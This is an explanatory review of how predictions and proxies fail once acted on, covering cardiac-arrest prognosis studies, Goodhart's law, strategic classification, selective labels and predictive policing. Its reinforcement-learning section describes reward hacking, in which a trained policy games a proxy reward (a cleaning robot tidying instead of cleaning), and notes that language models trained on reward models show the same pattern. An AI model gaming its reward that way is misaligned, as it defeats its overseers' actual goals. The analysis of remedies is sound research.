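The usual advice when calibration fails is to update the model, which creates a more serious practical problem. If the cancer centre retrains on its new data, the forecast for fast-growing tumours drops to 20%, which is correct under the new policy. The centre continues to withhold radiotherapy from these patients, and from then on the model is calibrated before and after every deployment. The theorem applies to the retrained model, since deploying it changes nothing, but by then the harmful policy is the baseline. Calibration after deployment is weak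 evidence on its own, since a calibrated forecaster may explain none of the variance in outcomes. The useful evidence here came from the comparison with the original forecasts, which is lost when the model is updated.

### Withdrawal of life support after cardiac arrest

The best-studied clinical case involves patients who remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Most of those who die in intensive care die after life support is withdrawn, often because doctors expect severe brain damage. If a certain scan result always leads to withdrawal, every patient with that result dies, and researchers studying the scan will find no false alarms. Doctors learn from the same deaths, so their experience can't show them when they are too pessimistic.

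Researchers can't observe what would have happened with continued treatment, so they estimate it. One approach is to match patients whose doctors withdrew life support early with similar patients whose doctors didn't. NEJM Journal Watch summarises two such studies. The first, from 2016, estimated that 26% of patients could have survived if doctors had waited, with 16% neurologically intact. The second matched 459 patients who had life support withdrawn within three days to 1,162 who didn't. Of those 1,162 patients, 43% survived with a good neurological outcome.

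These comparisons can err in either direction. Doctors probably withdraw life support early from the patients who look worst, including in ways the data don't record, which makes the comparison group too healthy. But doctors may also have withdrawn life support from some comparison patients later, which would hide recoveries in that group too.

Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, dealt with the second problem by looking for comparison patients in places where doctors rarely withdraw life support. They took 497 patients from two international trials whose doctors had withdrawn it for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after the arrest. They searched a Korean registry and an Italian study for patients similar in age, the circumstances of the arrest and other factors. They also required an exact match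 on the number of unfavourable signs, as listed in the 2021 European guidelines.

The results depended on those signs. Among patients with at least two, the number the guidelines require to predict a poor outcome, none of the 133 Korean or 69 Italian matches had regained independence after six months. Nor had any of the 413 such patients in the two comparison groups before matching, which is consistent with a true recovery rate of up to about 0.7%. Withdrawal therefore seems to have prevented few recoveries, if any, among these patients. However, 15% of the Korean matches and 25% of the Italian ones survived with severe disability, while all the matched patients in the trials died.

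When Lagebrant and colleagues included patients with fewer signs, 55 of 298 matched Korean patients (18%) and 43 of 166 matched Italian patients (26%) had a good outcome, compared with at most one patient in the matched trial groups. They estimated that 17 to 18% of all patients whose doctors had withdrawn life support would have recovered with continued treatment, after weighting the comparison patients to resemble that group.

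In their abstract, they apply the 18% to patients with an indeterminate prognosis, meaning fewer than two signs, but they calculated it for all the withdrawals. The rate among indeterminate patients should be higher, because nobody with two or more signs recovered. In the Korean comparison, 150 of the 298 matches had at least two signs, so the 55 recoveries came from the other 148, a rate of 37%. The same calculation gives 46% for the Italian matches.

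Those rates probably overstate how often withdrawal prevented a recovery. The trial patients had typically undergone four of the guideline examinations and the Korean matches only two, so the trial doctors may have had reasons for pessimism that the matching missed. Also, when the researchers matched all eligible trial patients with those in the comparison groups, good outcomes were about equally common, at 31 to 32%. But this doesn't refute the estimate, since 85 more recoveries among the 2,768 eligible trial patients would have raised the rate by only three percentage points.

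Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, started with 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre. They selected the 1,431 who had died in hospital without meeting the criteria for brain death, because these patients' potential to recover was uncertain. Of these, 867 had died after doctors withdrew life support for neurological reasons. The other 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, but doctors' earlier pessimism may have limited their treatment. Small groups drawn from 38 specialists reviewed each case, and each specialist independently estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

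In 64% of cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, but the median estimate was below 1%. The 64% is not the share of patients who would have recovered. All the experts on a case put the chance at 1% or more in 16% of cases, at 5% or more in about 5%, and at 10% or more in only 18 of the 1,431 cases.

The experts recognised recoveries. The researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, and no expert gave any of them a chance of recovery of 25% or less. But the experts' estimates for the patients who died could not be checked. The experts knew that these patients had died, and they had trained in hospitals where withdrawal is common. Experts from the treating hospital were somewhat more pessimistic than outsiders.

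A median chance of recovery below 1% is hard to reconcile with an estimate that 17% would have recovered, especially since Elmer and colleagues used the looser definition of a good outcome. Part of the gap must come from differences between the patients, because Elmer and colleagues included those who died of organ failure or within the first three days. The rest could arise because the experts share the pessimism under study, or because the Korean and Italian patients were less ill than their matches. But Korean and Italian doctors might treat apparently hopeless patients less intensively even if they never withdraw life support, which would make the estimate from that comparison too low.

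The evidence is more consistent about where the risk lies. It is small when several tests agree and much larger when doctors act on an uncertain prognosis, which they do fairly often. *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that doctors limited treatment early for about a third of the German hospital patients whose prognosis was indeterminate.

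Elmer and colleagues note that families can reasonably choose to withdraw life support even when recovery is possible, for example because they doubt that the patient would accept the likely quality of life. But families need a reliable estimate of the chance of recovery to make that choice.

### Warnings that look worse because they work

The opposite mistake is to abandon a useful model because its accuracy fell. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and offers extra follow-up to those at high risk. If the follow-up works, these patients stay at home and the predictions turn out wrong. The same happens to the forecasts of a school's early warning system when the students it flags get help that works.

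Preventing readmissions among the patients a model flags as high-risk can make the model look less accurate, so a more effective follow-up programme can seem like a stronger reason to scrap the model. Suppose that without follow-up, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would be readmitted, giving the model an AUC of 0.70. If follow-up halves readmissions in the high-risk group, the AUC drops to 0.60. If it prevents seven of every eight, only 5 high-risk patients are readmitted and the AUC is 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

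Updating the model could undo the benefit as well. A model trained on the new data would rate the original high-risk group, now with a 5% readmission rate, as the safer group. The hospital would move its follow-up to the other patients, and the original group's readmission rate would go back to 40%.

A falling AUC may also mean that a model doesn't work well in a new hospital. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise both explanations for results such as a 2021 validation of a widely used sepsis model, but they offer no evidence that the model's warnings helped patients. To distinguish between the explanations, the hospital would need to know what happens to similar high-risk patients when nobody acts on the warning.

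### Testing the policy instead of the prediction

According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, current guidance on validating medical prediction models focuses on discrimination and calibration. The US Food and Drug Administration's principles for machine learning in medical devices call for monitoring after deployment, but they seem to focus on predictive performance. The European Medicines Agency's reflection paper on AI also recommends planning monitoring in advance, but only of predictive performance. Under either approach, the cancer centre could report a rising AUC, while the hospital would have to explain a falling AUC even though its follow-up programme succeeded.

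The critics want evidence of how patients fare under the policy that uses the model. A hospital could compare outcomes before and after deployment, but other treatments and survival trends may also change over that period. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer a cluster randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Randomising caregivers instead of patients avoids asking a doctor to ignore what they learned from using the model on one patient when treating another.

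In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show six-month survival of 40% among patients whose doctors used the model and 50% among the rest. This comparison wouldn't require knowing the AUC or whether any individual prediction was right.

A trial that starts too late can miss the harm. Suppose the cancer centre tests its retrained model only after withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours has become standard practice. Doctors in both arms withhold the treatment, survival is 40% in both, and the trial finds no harm. The trial can detect the mistake only if doctors in one arm give the treatment that is normally withheld. This is ethically difficult with life support, which is one reason Lagebrant and colleagues used matching. A trial could avoid randomising withdrawal itself by assigning hospitals to different rules for when to reassess an uncertain prognosis.

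Van Amsterdam and colleagues also want developers to forecast each patient's outcome with and without the treatment, like the conditional forecasts in the previous section. The cancer centre would then have seen forecasts of 60% with or without treatment for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing ones, and could have chosen correctly. But its records contained no untreated patients, so it couldn't have learned the forecasts without treatment from them. Such models need large randomised trials, or observational data that record everything relevant to both the treatment decision and the outcome.

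Other recent proposals would repair the data or help people anticipate the problem. Elmer and colleagues suggest including expert estimates in prognostic models, perhaps as a range set by the most optimistic and most pessimistic experts, so that researchers needn't count every death after withdrawal as inevitable. *Large-scale automated phenotyping of cardiac arrest and withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (2026) describes machine-learning models, trained on records from two major hospitals, that identify which patients died after withdrawal. These models would let researchers separate such deaths from others in much larger datasets, although they can't determine who would have lived. Fybish and Susnjak offer a matrix for rating how strongly a model's predictions affect outcomes and how serious the consequences are. Developers can use the ratings to decide how much human or technical intervention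 a model needs.

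## How a proxy separates from its target when it is optimised

In the medical examples, acting on a prediction changed what happened to patients. A proxy can also diverge from its target while the target stays the same, as when applicants close credit cards only to improve their credit scores.

Such cases usually go under the name of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish four variants:

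- Regressional: choosing cases with a high proxy value also selects for errors that happen to be favourable. A school that admits the applicants with the best marks in one exam admits some who were merely lucky that day.
- Extremal: very high proxy values lie outside the range in which anyone observed the relationship. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than its design allows, so its readings stop tracking storm damage.
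- Causal: the person who acts on the proxy changes its link to the target. Someone who builds many windmills on a windy site slows the wind there.
- Adversarial: other people respond to the proxy with goals of their own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward.

Regressional and extremal effects can occur even when someone picks from a fixed set of cases and nobody reacts. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable with any inexact proxy, but how much damage it does depends on what the proxy's errors look like.

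### When the proxy is the target plus an error

Suppose the proxy M equals the target G plus an error unrelated to G, and both G and the error follow normal distributions (bell curves) with mean 0 and variance 1. Since G and the error have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of M, so a case with a proxy value of m has an expected target value of m/2.

High proxy scores overstate the target, but selecting by them still helps. A case that scores 4 on the proxy has an expected target value of 2, compared with 1 for a case that scores 2. The top 1% of cases by proxy average 3.77 on the proxy and 1.88 on the target. Choosing the top 1% by the target itself would give an average target value of 2.67.

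*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Under a "weak" Goodhart's law, pushing the proxy higher eventually stops helping the target, while under a "strong" one it harms the target. The paper distinguishes the two by the correlation between proxy and target among the top-scoring cases, which is close to zero in the weak case and negative in the strong one.

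Suppose the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the error follows one of three distributions. The first is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second is exponential with a mean of 0.1. The third is a power law in which errors are at least 0.1 and an error twice as large is 32 times as rare.

| Proxy value | Average target, normal error | Average target, exponential error | Average target, power-law error |
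|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

A proxy value of 2 requires an error of 1 if the target is 1, and an error of 2 if the target is 0. Under the power law, the smaller error is 32 times as likely, so a proxy value of 2 is good evidence that the target is 1. A proxy value of 100 requires an error of 99 or 100, and these are almost equally likely, so it gives almost no evidence about the target. The average target at that proxy value falls back to about 0.5, the average for all cases.

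With exponential errors, each additional 0.1 makes an error rarer by the same factor, whatever its size. A score of 10 is therefore as informative as a score of 2, and the average target stays at 0.90. Normal errors become rare so quickly that a very high score almost guarantees a target near 1. If the target is also normal, however, the correlation between score and target among the top cases falls towards zero, though extremely slowly, so El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this as a very weak case of Goodhart's law.

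An ordinary validation study could easily lead an evaluator to choose the wrong proxy here. Across all cases, the power-law proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the target, compared with 0.94 for the other two. Only about three cases in 100,000 have a power-law proxy value above 2. A bank choosing among a few hundred applicants would probably never see one, but an algorithm that searches through many millions of options would find them.

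El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. For a correlation of 0.99, the rule is to select no fewer than the top 14%. This is too cautious for the power-law example, where the average target keeps rising until the selection shrinks to about the top 5%. The safe limit also depends on the tail of the errors, so the correlation alone doesn't determine it.

Two of their other results show that the tail matters even more. If the target has a sufficiently heavier tail than the error, the correlation among the top cases approaches 1, so the proxy becomes more reliable under selection. But if the error has its heaviest tail where the target is worst, maximising the proxy can drive the average target down without limit. This can happen even if the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target. Telling which case applies requires data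 on extreme values, which are scarce.

These theorems describe selection from fixed cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose user's taste drifts towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure used to choose the algorithm's settings assumed much less drift than occurred. Across 100,000 random settings, this measure correlated at 0.8 with the user's actual satisfaction. Yet the setting that scored best on the measure produced a satisfaction of only 986, while the best setting produced 56,539. They don't regard this simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it illustrates how a test on unchanging users can miss a failure that deployment causes.

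### Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning keeps adjusting a policy to earn more of a proxy reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain geometrically why the target reward often rises at first and then falls. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later actions. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and any reward increases fastest in one fixed direction through it. The angle between the proxy's direction and the target's measures how much the two rewards differ.

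In a simplified example, a cleaning robot has 30 hours to clean rooms. A thorough clean takes two hours per room, and a quick tidy takes one. The owner wants thoroughly clean rooms, but the reward counts every room that looks clean, whether it was thoroughly cleaned or quickly tidied. On a graph with quick tidies on the horizontal axis and thorough cleans on the vertical axis, the target increases fastest straight up and the proxy increases fastest along the diagonal, so the angle between the two directions is 45 degrees.

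Training starts from no cleaning at all and raises the proxy as fast as possible, which means adding both kinds of cleaning equally. The proxy and the target both rise until the robot does ten of each and has no hours left. It can then earn more reward only by replacing each thorough clean with two quick tidies, which take the same time. Training ends with 30 tidied rooms and no thoroughly clean ones. The proxy has gone from 0 to 20 to 30, and the target from 0 to 10 and back to 0.

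An angle below 90 degrees therefore guarantees only that the first stretch of training helps. Each time the path meets a new face of the solid, it turns, and the new direction may lead downhill for the target. The proxy also rises more slowly after each turn, and Karwowski and colleagues base a stopping rule on this. Let θ be the largest angle by which the target might differ from the proxy. Training should stop when

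(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (steepest slope of the proxy).

For the robot, the steepest slope is 1.41, so with θ = 45 degrees the rule's limit is 1. The proxy gains 1.41 per unit of distance on the first stretch but only 0.45 along the time limit, so the rule stops training at ten cleans of each kind. If the owner knew that the angle was at most 18 degrees, the rule's limit would be 0.44 and training could continue, because no target that close to the proxy would decrease along the time limit.

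The rule protects against the worst target within the angle, so it can lose reward when the real target is better than that worst case. Suppose the owner values a quick tidy at 0.8 of a thorough clean but can't rule out an angle of 45 degrees. Stopping at ten quick tidies and ten thorough cleans gives a value of 18, but continuing would have given 24.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. In 19.3% of the experiments, the target reward rose and then fell as training pushed harder on the proxy. The researchers built each proxy by blending two random reward functions, so this percentage is weak evidence of how often real rewards fail. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the environment.

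The rule also needs a correct value of θ. If the real angle is larger than the value used, the result can be as bad as it would be without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ by having experts judge the true reward, which may be expensive. Developers who train language models against a learned reward model see a similar rise and fall, and have the same difficulty knowing when to stop.

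*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the turning point in advance for general-purpose AI systems, so developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise. The dependence on θ supports the first claim. The paper also says that the strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation. This is less certain, because it depends on angles and error tails that nobody has measured for such systems.

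### Proxies that leave something out

Some proxies omit part of the target. In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a model in which several desirable features compete for limited resources and the proxy depends on only some of them. They showed that when the proxy reaches its maximum, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, someone could raise the proxy further by lowering that feature and using the freed resources on a feature that the proxy includes.

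Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of a university department that maximises its number of publications. This may help at first, but eventually the staff flood journals with variations of the same paper, because the count doesn't measure originality or significance.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concluded that, under a plausible condition called compactness, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually lowers true utility. Compactness roughly means that trading one feature for another forever must either exceed the available resources or push true utility below any chosen level. Neth agrees that proxy optimisation often turns harmful but objects to their argument.

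One objection is that the theorem establishes harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. In Neth's example, value is the sum of happiness and beauty, and each extra unit of either takes twice the resources of the one before. Someone who maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If they started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to about 4.25, but if they started with 2 of each, it rises from 4 to about 4.25, even though the example satisfies compactness. Beauty can't go below zero, which limits the loss.

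Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit. Proxies can clearly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It holds when some feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy drives that feature to its minimum, so it must leave things worse than they started. The example starting from 3 and 3 meets this condition, but the one starting from 2 and 2 doesn't.

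This repairs the argument, though it assumes much of what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted to prove. The repaired argument is useful in practice for identifying what to ask about a particular proxy. For the department, the question is whether any number of publications could make up for losing all significance, and the answer is probably no. But the result covers only the end point of optimisation. It doesn't establish when the decline begins, or whether a department with limited time and ambition would ever reach that end point.

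### Applicants who game and applicants who improve

People judged by a proxy can also change it themselves. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game in which the decision-maker publishes a rule and people then alter their features if a better result makes it worthwhile. The decision-maker tries to choose a rule that will be accurate after people respond.

Some of these changes are genuine improvements, although early work treated them all as gaming. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, distinguishes causal features, such as debt, from proxy features, such as the number of credit cards. Only changes to causal features affect the outcome. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) describes a finer scheme with improvable, manipulable and immutable features.

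Retraining has different effects in the two cases. Suppose a bank predicts each borrower's capacity to repay by multiplying a financial score by a weight w. Without gaming, the score equals the capacity, so the best weight is 1 and the error is zero. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Now suppose borrowers inflate their scores more when the weight is higher, and some can do so more easily than others:

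reported score = true capacity + w × a,

where a measures how easily a borrower can game relative to the average. It also has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to capacity. The variance of the reported score is then 1 + w², so the best weight after retraining is 1/(1 + w²).

Starting from 1, the weight goes to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.61, and settles at about 0.68. When the weight is high, borrowers game the score more, which makes it less informative, so the bank lowers the weight. Borrowers then game it less, and the bank raises the weight again because the score is more informative. At the stable weight, the expected squared error is 0.32. A bank that anticipated the gaming would choose a weight of 0.59 and reduce the error to 0.29, but ordinary retraining wouldn't find that weight. *A Gentle Introduction to Gradient-Based Optimization and Variational Inequalities for Machine Learning* (2023) describes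 a version in which people take time to adapt, and the game can reach either of two equilibria, depending on whether the decision-maker acts proactively or reactively.

If everyone could game equally well, as in the credit simulation described earlier, the bank could correct for the shift and lose no accuracy. The changes would still have been a burden to the borrowers who made them, and an honest borrower who made none would look worse than before. Podimata reports research showing that rules designed to resist gaming can disproportionately burden disadvantaged groups.

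Now suppose borrowers raise their scores by becoming more able to repay. Capacity rises with the score, so the best weight remains 1 and the error zero. Retraining leaves the model unchanged, and the borrowers end up better off.

A real model usually contains both features that affect repayment and features that only correlate with it, and the bank may not know which are which. Suppose that debt affects repayment and the number of credit cards doesn't, but people with many cards tend to have large debts. A bank might give weight to both. If applicants then close cards without reducing their debts, the new data will include people with few cards and large debts who default, and retraining will shift weight from cards to debt. Podimata describes a proof by Bechavod and colleagues that, in a linear model, repeated retraining recovers the true effects of the features even when they are correlated.

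This works because the bank can see who repays. A bank that wants to encourage improvement from the start has to work out in advance which features cause repayment. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) proves that any successful attempt to encourage improvement must solve a causal inference problem. It isn't always obvious which features are causes. For example, an employer who rewards punctuality may or may not make staff more productive. Prediction also becomes harder. *Federated Bilevel Performative Prediction* (2026) cites work by Horowitz and Rosenfeld in which changing a feature also changes the true outcome, so two shifts in the data interact.

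Most of this work is theoretical, and Podimata writes that the field still needs a concrete application where researchers could deploy these methods and compare them with others.

### Whether performative prediction is Goodhart's law under another name

Goodhart's Law and the newer theory of performative prediction both concern measurements that go wrong once people act on them, but Kehrenberg and colleagues deny that the newer theory is "merely a re-packaging of Goodhart's Law". They accept gamed credit scores as examples of the law, but point out that a prediction of the fastest route can fail simply because drivers follow it, without anyone manipulating anything. They present the opposing view as an impression they want to avoid and don't attribute it to anyone.

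Their example is decisive only if Goodhart's law requires manipulation, and Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant doesn't require it. A navigation service that sends drivers down a quiet road changes the traffic there, much as windmills change the wind, so Manheim and Garrabrant's broader definition could cover it.

There are better reasons to distinguish performativity from Goodhart's law. The school that admits lucky exam candidates shows a regressional Goodhart effect even though its choice doesn't change anyone's marks. A prediction can also become more accurate by influencing its outcome, as the forecast of a bank run did, whereas Goodhart's law concerns relationships that break down. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also stress that performativity can affect outcomes as well as features, while gaming affects only features.

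Goodhart's law and performativity still overlap a lot. *Strategic Classification* presents gaming as a consequence of Goodhart's law, and Perdomo and colleagues show that their framework includes strategic classification as a special case. Maier and colleagues base their argument on Goodhart's law and treat performativity as an additional source of error. They leave it out of their main analysis because they consider the results too preliminary.

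### Visible and self-confirming failure

The bank with the gamed score would soon notice that its squared error had risen from zero to 0.32. It can measure this error because closing credit cards doesn't change the record of who repaid. This is an ordinary failure, in which the proxy has separated from the target but the bank has independent evidence about the target.

Suppose the bank instead checks its score against another lender's, which also counts credit cards. Applicants who close cards improve both scores, so the scores still agree and the check passes. The department could have the same problem if the committee that judges its research is impressed by long publication lists. The committee's ratings would rise with the number of publications, while outside readers who saw a few papers without the list might notice that the work had got worse.

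Such a failure is visible if someone measures the target by a method that the proxy hasn't influenced, and self-confirming if no one does. For example, repayment records are an independent check on a credit score that applicants game by closing credit cards. But the same records are no longer independent if the score also sets the interest rate, because a high rate can cause the default that the score predicted.

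An independent measurement has to arrive in time and allow a fair comparison, though it doesn't have to cover every case. To remedy proxy failure, Neth favours stopping optimisation when things get worse, but admits that the decline is often hard to detect. The harm may be delayed, and true value may fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy. A lender whose defaults rise during a recession could blame the economy for years before suspecting that the score was at fault.

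## Evaluators that see only the cases they select

A bank can use repayment records to detect a gamed credit score, but only among people who got a loan. The bank in the first section that audits only its approvals has what researchers call selective labels. It knows every applicant's features but knows the outcome, or label, only for those it approved.

Most of the labels can be missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans with known outcomes that the American online lender LendingClub issued in 2012, and 337,277 applications that it rejected. Borrowers defaulted on 16% of the loans. If LendingClub had approved everyone, the default rate could have been from 2% (if all the rejected applicants had repaid) to 89% (if none had). The lender could compare rejected applicants who had credit scores of 660 or more with borrowers who had similar scores. But it made no loans to the 180,903 applicants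 with lower scores, so its records contain no direct evidence of whether they would have repaid.

In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls meeting this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. If the human loan officers had approved someone the model would have refused, the company could easily check the model's decision by looking up whether that person repaid. It had no such record for people the officers had refused but the model would have approved.

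Suppose the officers refused 100 people whom the model would have approved. Anywhere from none to all of them might have defaulted, so the number of defaults under the model is uncertain by 100. As D'Amour explains, Ben-Michael and colleagues showed that the uncertainty about the model's performance is proportional to the size of this group. A company can shrink the group by combining data from officers who follow different rules. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses such differences to train models as well as to evaluate them. Combining data doesn't help with applicants whom every officer refuses.

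### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

Suppose a lender gains 20 when a borrower repays a loan of 100 and loses 80 when the borrower defaults. It breaks even if 80% of borrowers repay. In one group of applicants, 90% would repay, but the lender believes only 70% would. It therefore expects to lose 10 per loan and refuses them all. It would have gained 10 per loan, but nothing it observes contradicts its belief.

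The opposite mistake is easier to discover. If the lender believed that 90% would repay and only 70% did, it would make the loans, lose an average of 10 on each, and eventually notice. A lender that learns only from its own loans therefore tends to correct estimates that are too optimistic but not those that are too pessimistic.

The first situation is an example of what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. All players do what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). Their beliefs about what would happen if they acted differently can be wrong. A Nash equilibrium is more demanding, because each player's strategy must be a best response to what the others would really do.

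Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, give an example from monetary policy. A policymaker gets 2 points if unemployment is low and 1 point if inflation is low. Unemployment will be low whatever the policymaker does, but the policymaker wrongly believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment.

| Policy | Payoff the policymaker expects | Actual payoff |
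|---|---|---|
| Low inflation | 1 | 3 |
| High inflation | 2 | 2 |

The policymaker chooses high inflation, expects a payoff of 2 and gets 2. (The paper gives the payoff as 1, but the points it assigns add up to 2.) Because this forecast is correct, only trying the other policy would reveal the error.

Small trials can also mislead. In another of their examples, two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. If one country stops, the investor moves everything to the other, leaving the first with nothing. An economist who studied such cases would conclude that monopolies are essential. But if both countries stopped, the investor would stay in both, and the combined benefit to each country and the investor would be 4, compared with 3 when both grant monopolies.

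How long a false belief lasts depends partly on patience. Fudenberg and Levine simulated a player choosing between a safe option worth 0 and an untried one that pays +1 or −1. In one case, the player initially put the chance of success at 40% when it was 60%. A player who valued each period half as much as the one before never tried the new option. A player who valued each period 90% as much as the one before got about half of the available gain on average. But when the initial estimate was 25% and the true chance was 75%, even this more patient player never tried the new option.

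Some evidence suggests that people lose a lot this way. In a standard bargaining experiment, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Fudenberg and Levine report that responders lost money by rejecting offers, but proposers lost three to five times as much by not knowing which lower offers responders would accept. The inflation story, however, is probably too simple as history. Fudenberg and Levine cite work by Sargent, Williams and Zha, who argue that a self-confirming equilibrium can't adequately explain American inflation in the 1970s and 1980s, and that a model in which policymakers gradually correct their beliefs fits better.

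### Retraining on approved applicants

More data of the same kind won't necessarily correct the lender. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) studies lenders who approve everyone above a fixed cut-off. If a lender has never lent to a group, its past loans include nobody from that group, so the profit it calculates for a new rule from those loans is the same whether the rule approves the group or refuses it. A rule that keeps refusing the group can therefore look like the best one available. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a lender can correct this mistake by sometimes approving people from every part of the population.

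*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) adds selective labels to the retraining framework described earlier. It proves that one round of retraining on approved applicants can produce a model as far from the right one as the parameter range allows, even if the model has no effect on the population.

In their example, every applicant would repay, but a feature used to predict repayment is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%. The model multiplies the feature by a weight, which can't be negative, and converts the result into a forecast of repayment. The lender approves anyone whose forecast is at least 50%, so any positive weight leads it to refuse the 90% with −1. The approved applicants all repay, so retraining on them raises the weight to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model forecasts 95% repayment for approved applicants, which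 is close to the truth, and 5% for refused applicants, who would all have repaid. Retraining on data from all applicants would set the weight to 0, and the lender would approve everyone.

This example is deliberately extreme. The model has no constant term, so it can't forecast a high chance of repayment for both groups at once. A more flexible model might do better by luck, but the data from approved applicants still couldn't determine its forecast for applicants who weren't approved.

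Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious form of retraining. For each refused applicant, the lender specifies a range that should contain the true chance of repayment, and then trains the model against an upper bound on the loss over that range. After one round, the distance from the model that complete data would have produced is at most proportional to

(share of applicants refused) × (average width of their ranges).

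If the lender refuses 90% of applicants and knows nothing about them, the ranges run from 0 to 1 and the product is 0.9. If it can narrow each range to a width of 0.2, the product falls to 0.18. In lending simulations, this method performed almost as well as retraining with complete data. To narrow the ranges, Valdrighi and colleagues use data from applicants the lender approved in the past, and assume that the chance of repayment changes only gradually as the model changes. If the ranges are wrong, the guarantee no longer holds.

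### Patrols that follow recorded crime

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send officers. Some of those records exist only because an officer was there to see the crime, so the software can increase the evidence from some places and reduce it elsewhere. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with a Pólya urn, a device from probability theory in which drawing a colour makes that colour more likely in future draws.

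One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each crime on record in B. Each day goes as follows:

1. The officer draws a ball and patrols A if it is red or B if it is black.
2. The officer finds a crime with a probability equal to the true crime rate of that district.
3. If the officer finds one, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. Otherwise only the original ball goes back.

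Suppose the two crime rates are equal and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first crime discovered makes the ratio 2 to 1, so the next discovery has a two-thirds chance of being in the same district. After two discoveries, ratios of 3 to 1, 2 to 2 and 1 to 3 are equally likely. The possible ratios remain equally likely after every further discovery, so the share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a value equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. There is a 40% chance that one of these identical districts ends up with more than 80% of the patrols.

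A longer history makes the split less random but doesn't make it right. Ensign and colleagues use data from two districts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents. If the districts' actual crime rates were equal, the urn would still stay close to the initial split of 62% to 38%. The prediction would also seem correct, because the officer would spend about 62% of days in the first district and so discover about 62% of new crimes there.

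If the rates differ at all, the share of patrols going to one district approaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues prove that this happens to B when the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B. When the officer visits both equally often, B produces 11 records for every 10 in A. B then gets more visits, which produce more records, and nothing in the urn model corrects the imbalance.

That result takes a very long time to appear, though. Red balls multiply at ten-elevenths of the rate of black ones, so if each district started with 1,000 records, B would typically need about two million records before it had twice as many as A. When the rates are this similar, the starting records matter far more over any realistic period than the eventual limit. Records concentrate much faster when the rates differ more or when the software discards old records.

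### Correcting for where the police looked

Ensign and colleagues' correction gives a discovery less weight the more likely the officer was to be there. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls have different colours.

For example, suppose both districts have a crime rate of 10% and the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B. The officer finds about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The second draw discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves 9 from each. If B's crime rate were 11%, about 10 of its records would remain, so the remaining records would match the ratio of the crime rates. With this second draw, the urn converges to that ratio from any starting point with balls of both colours.

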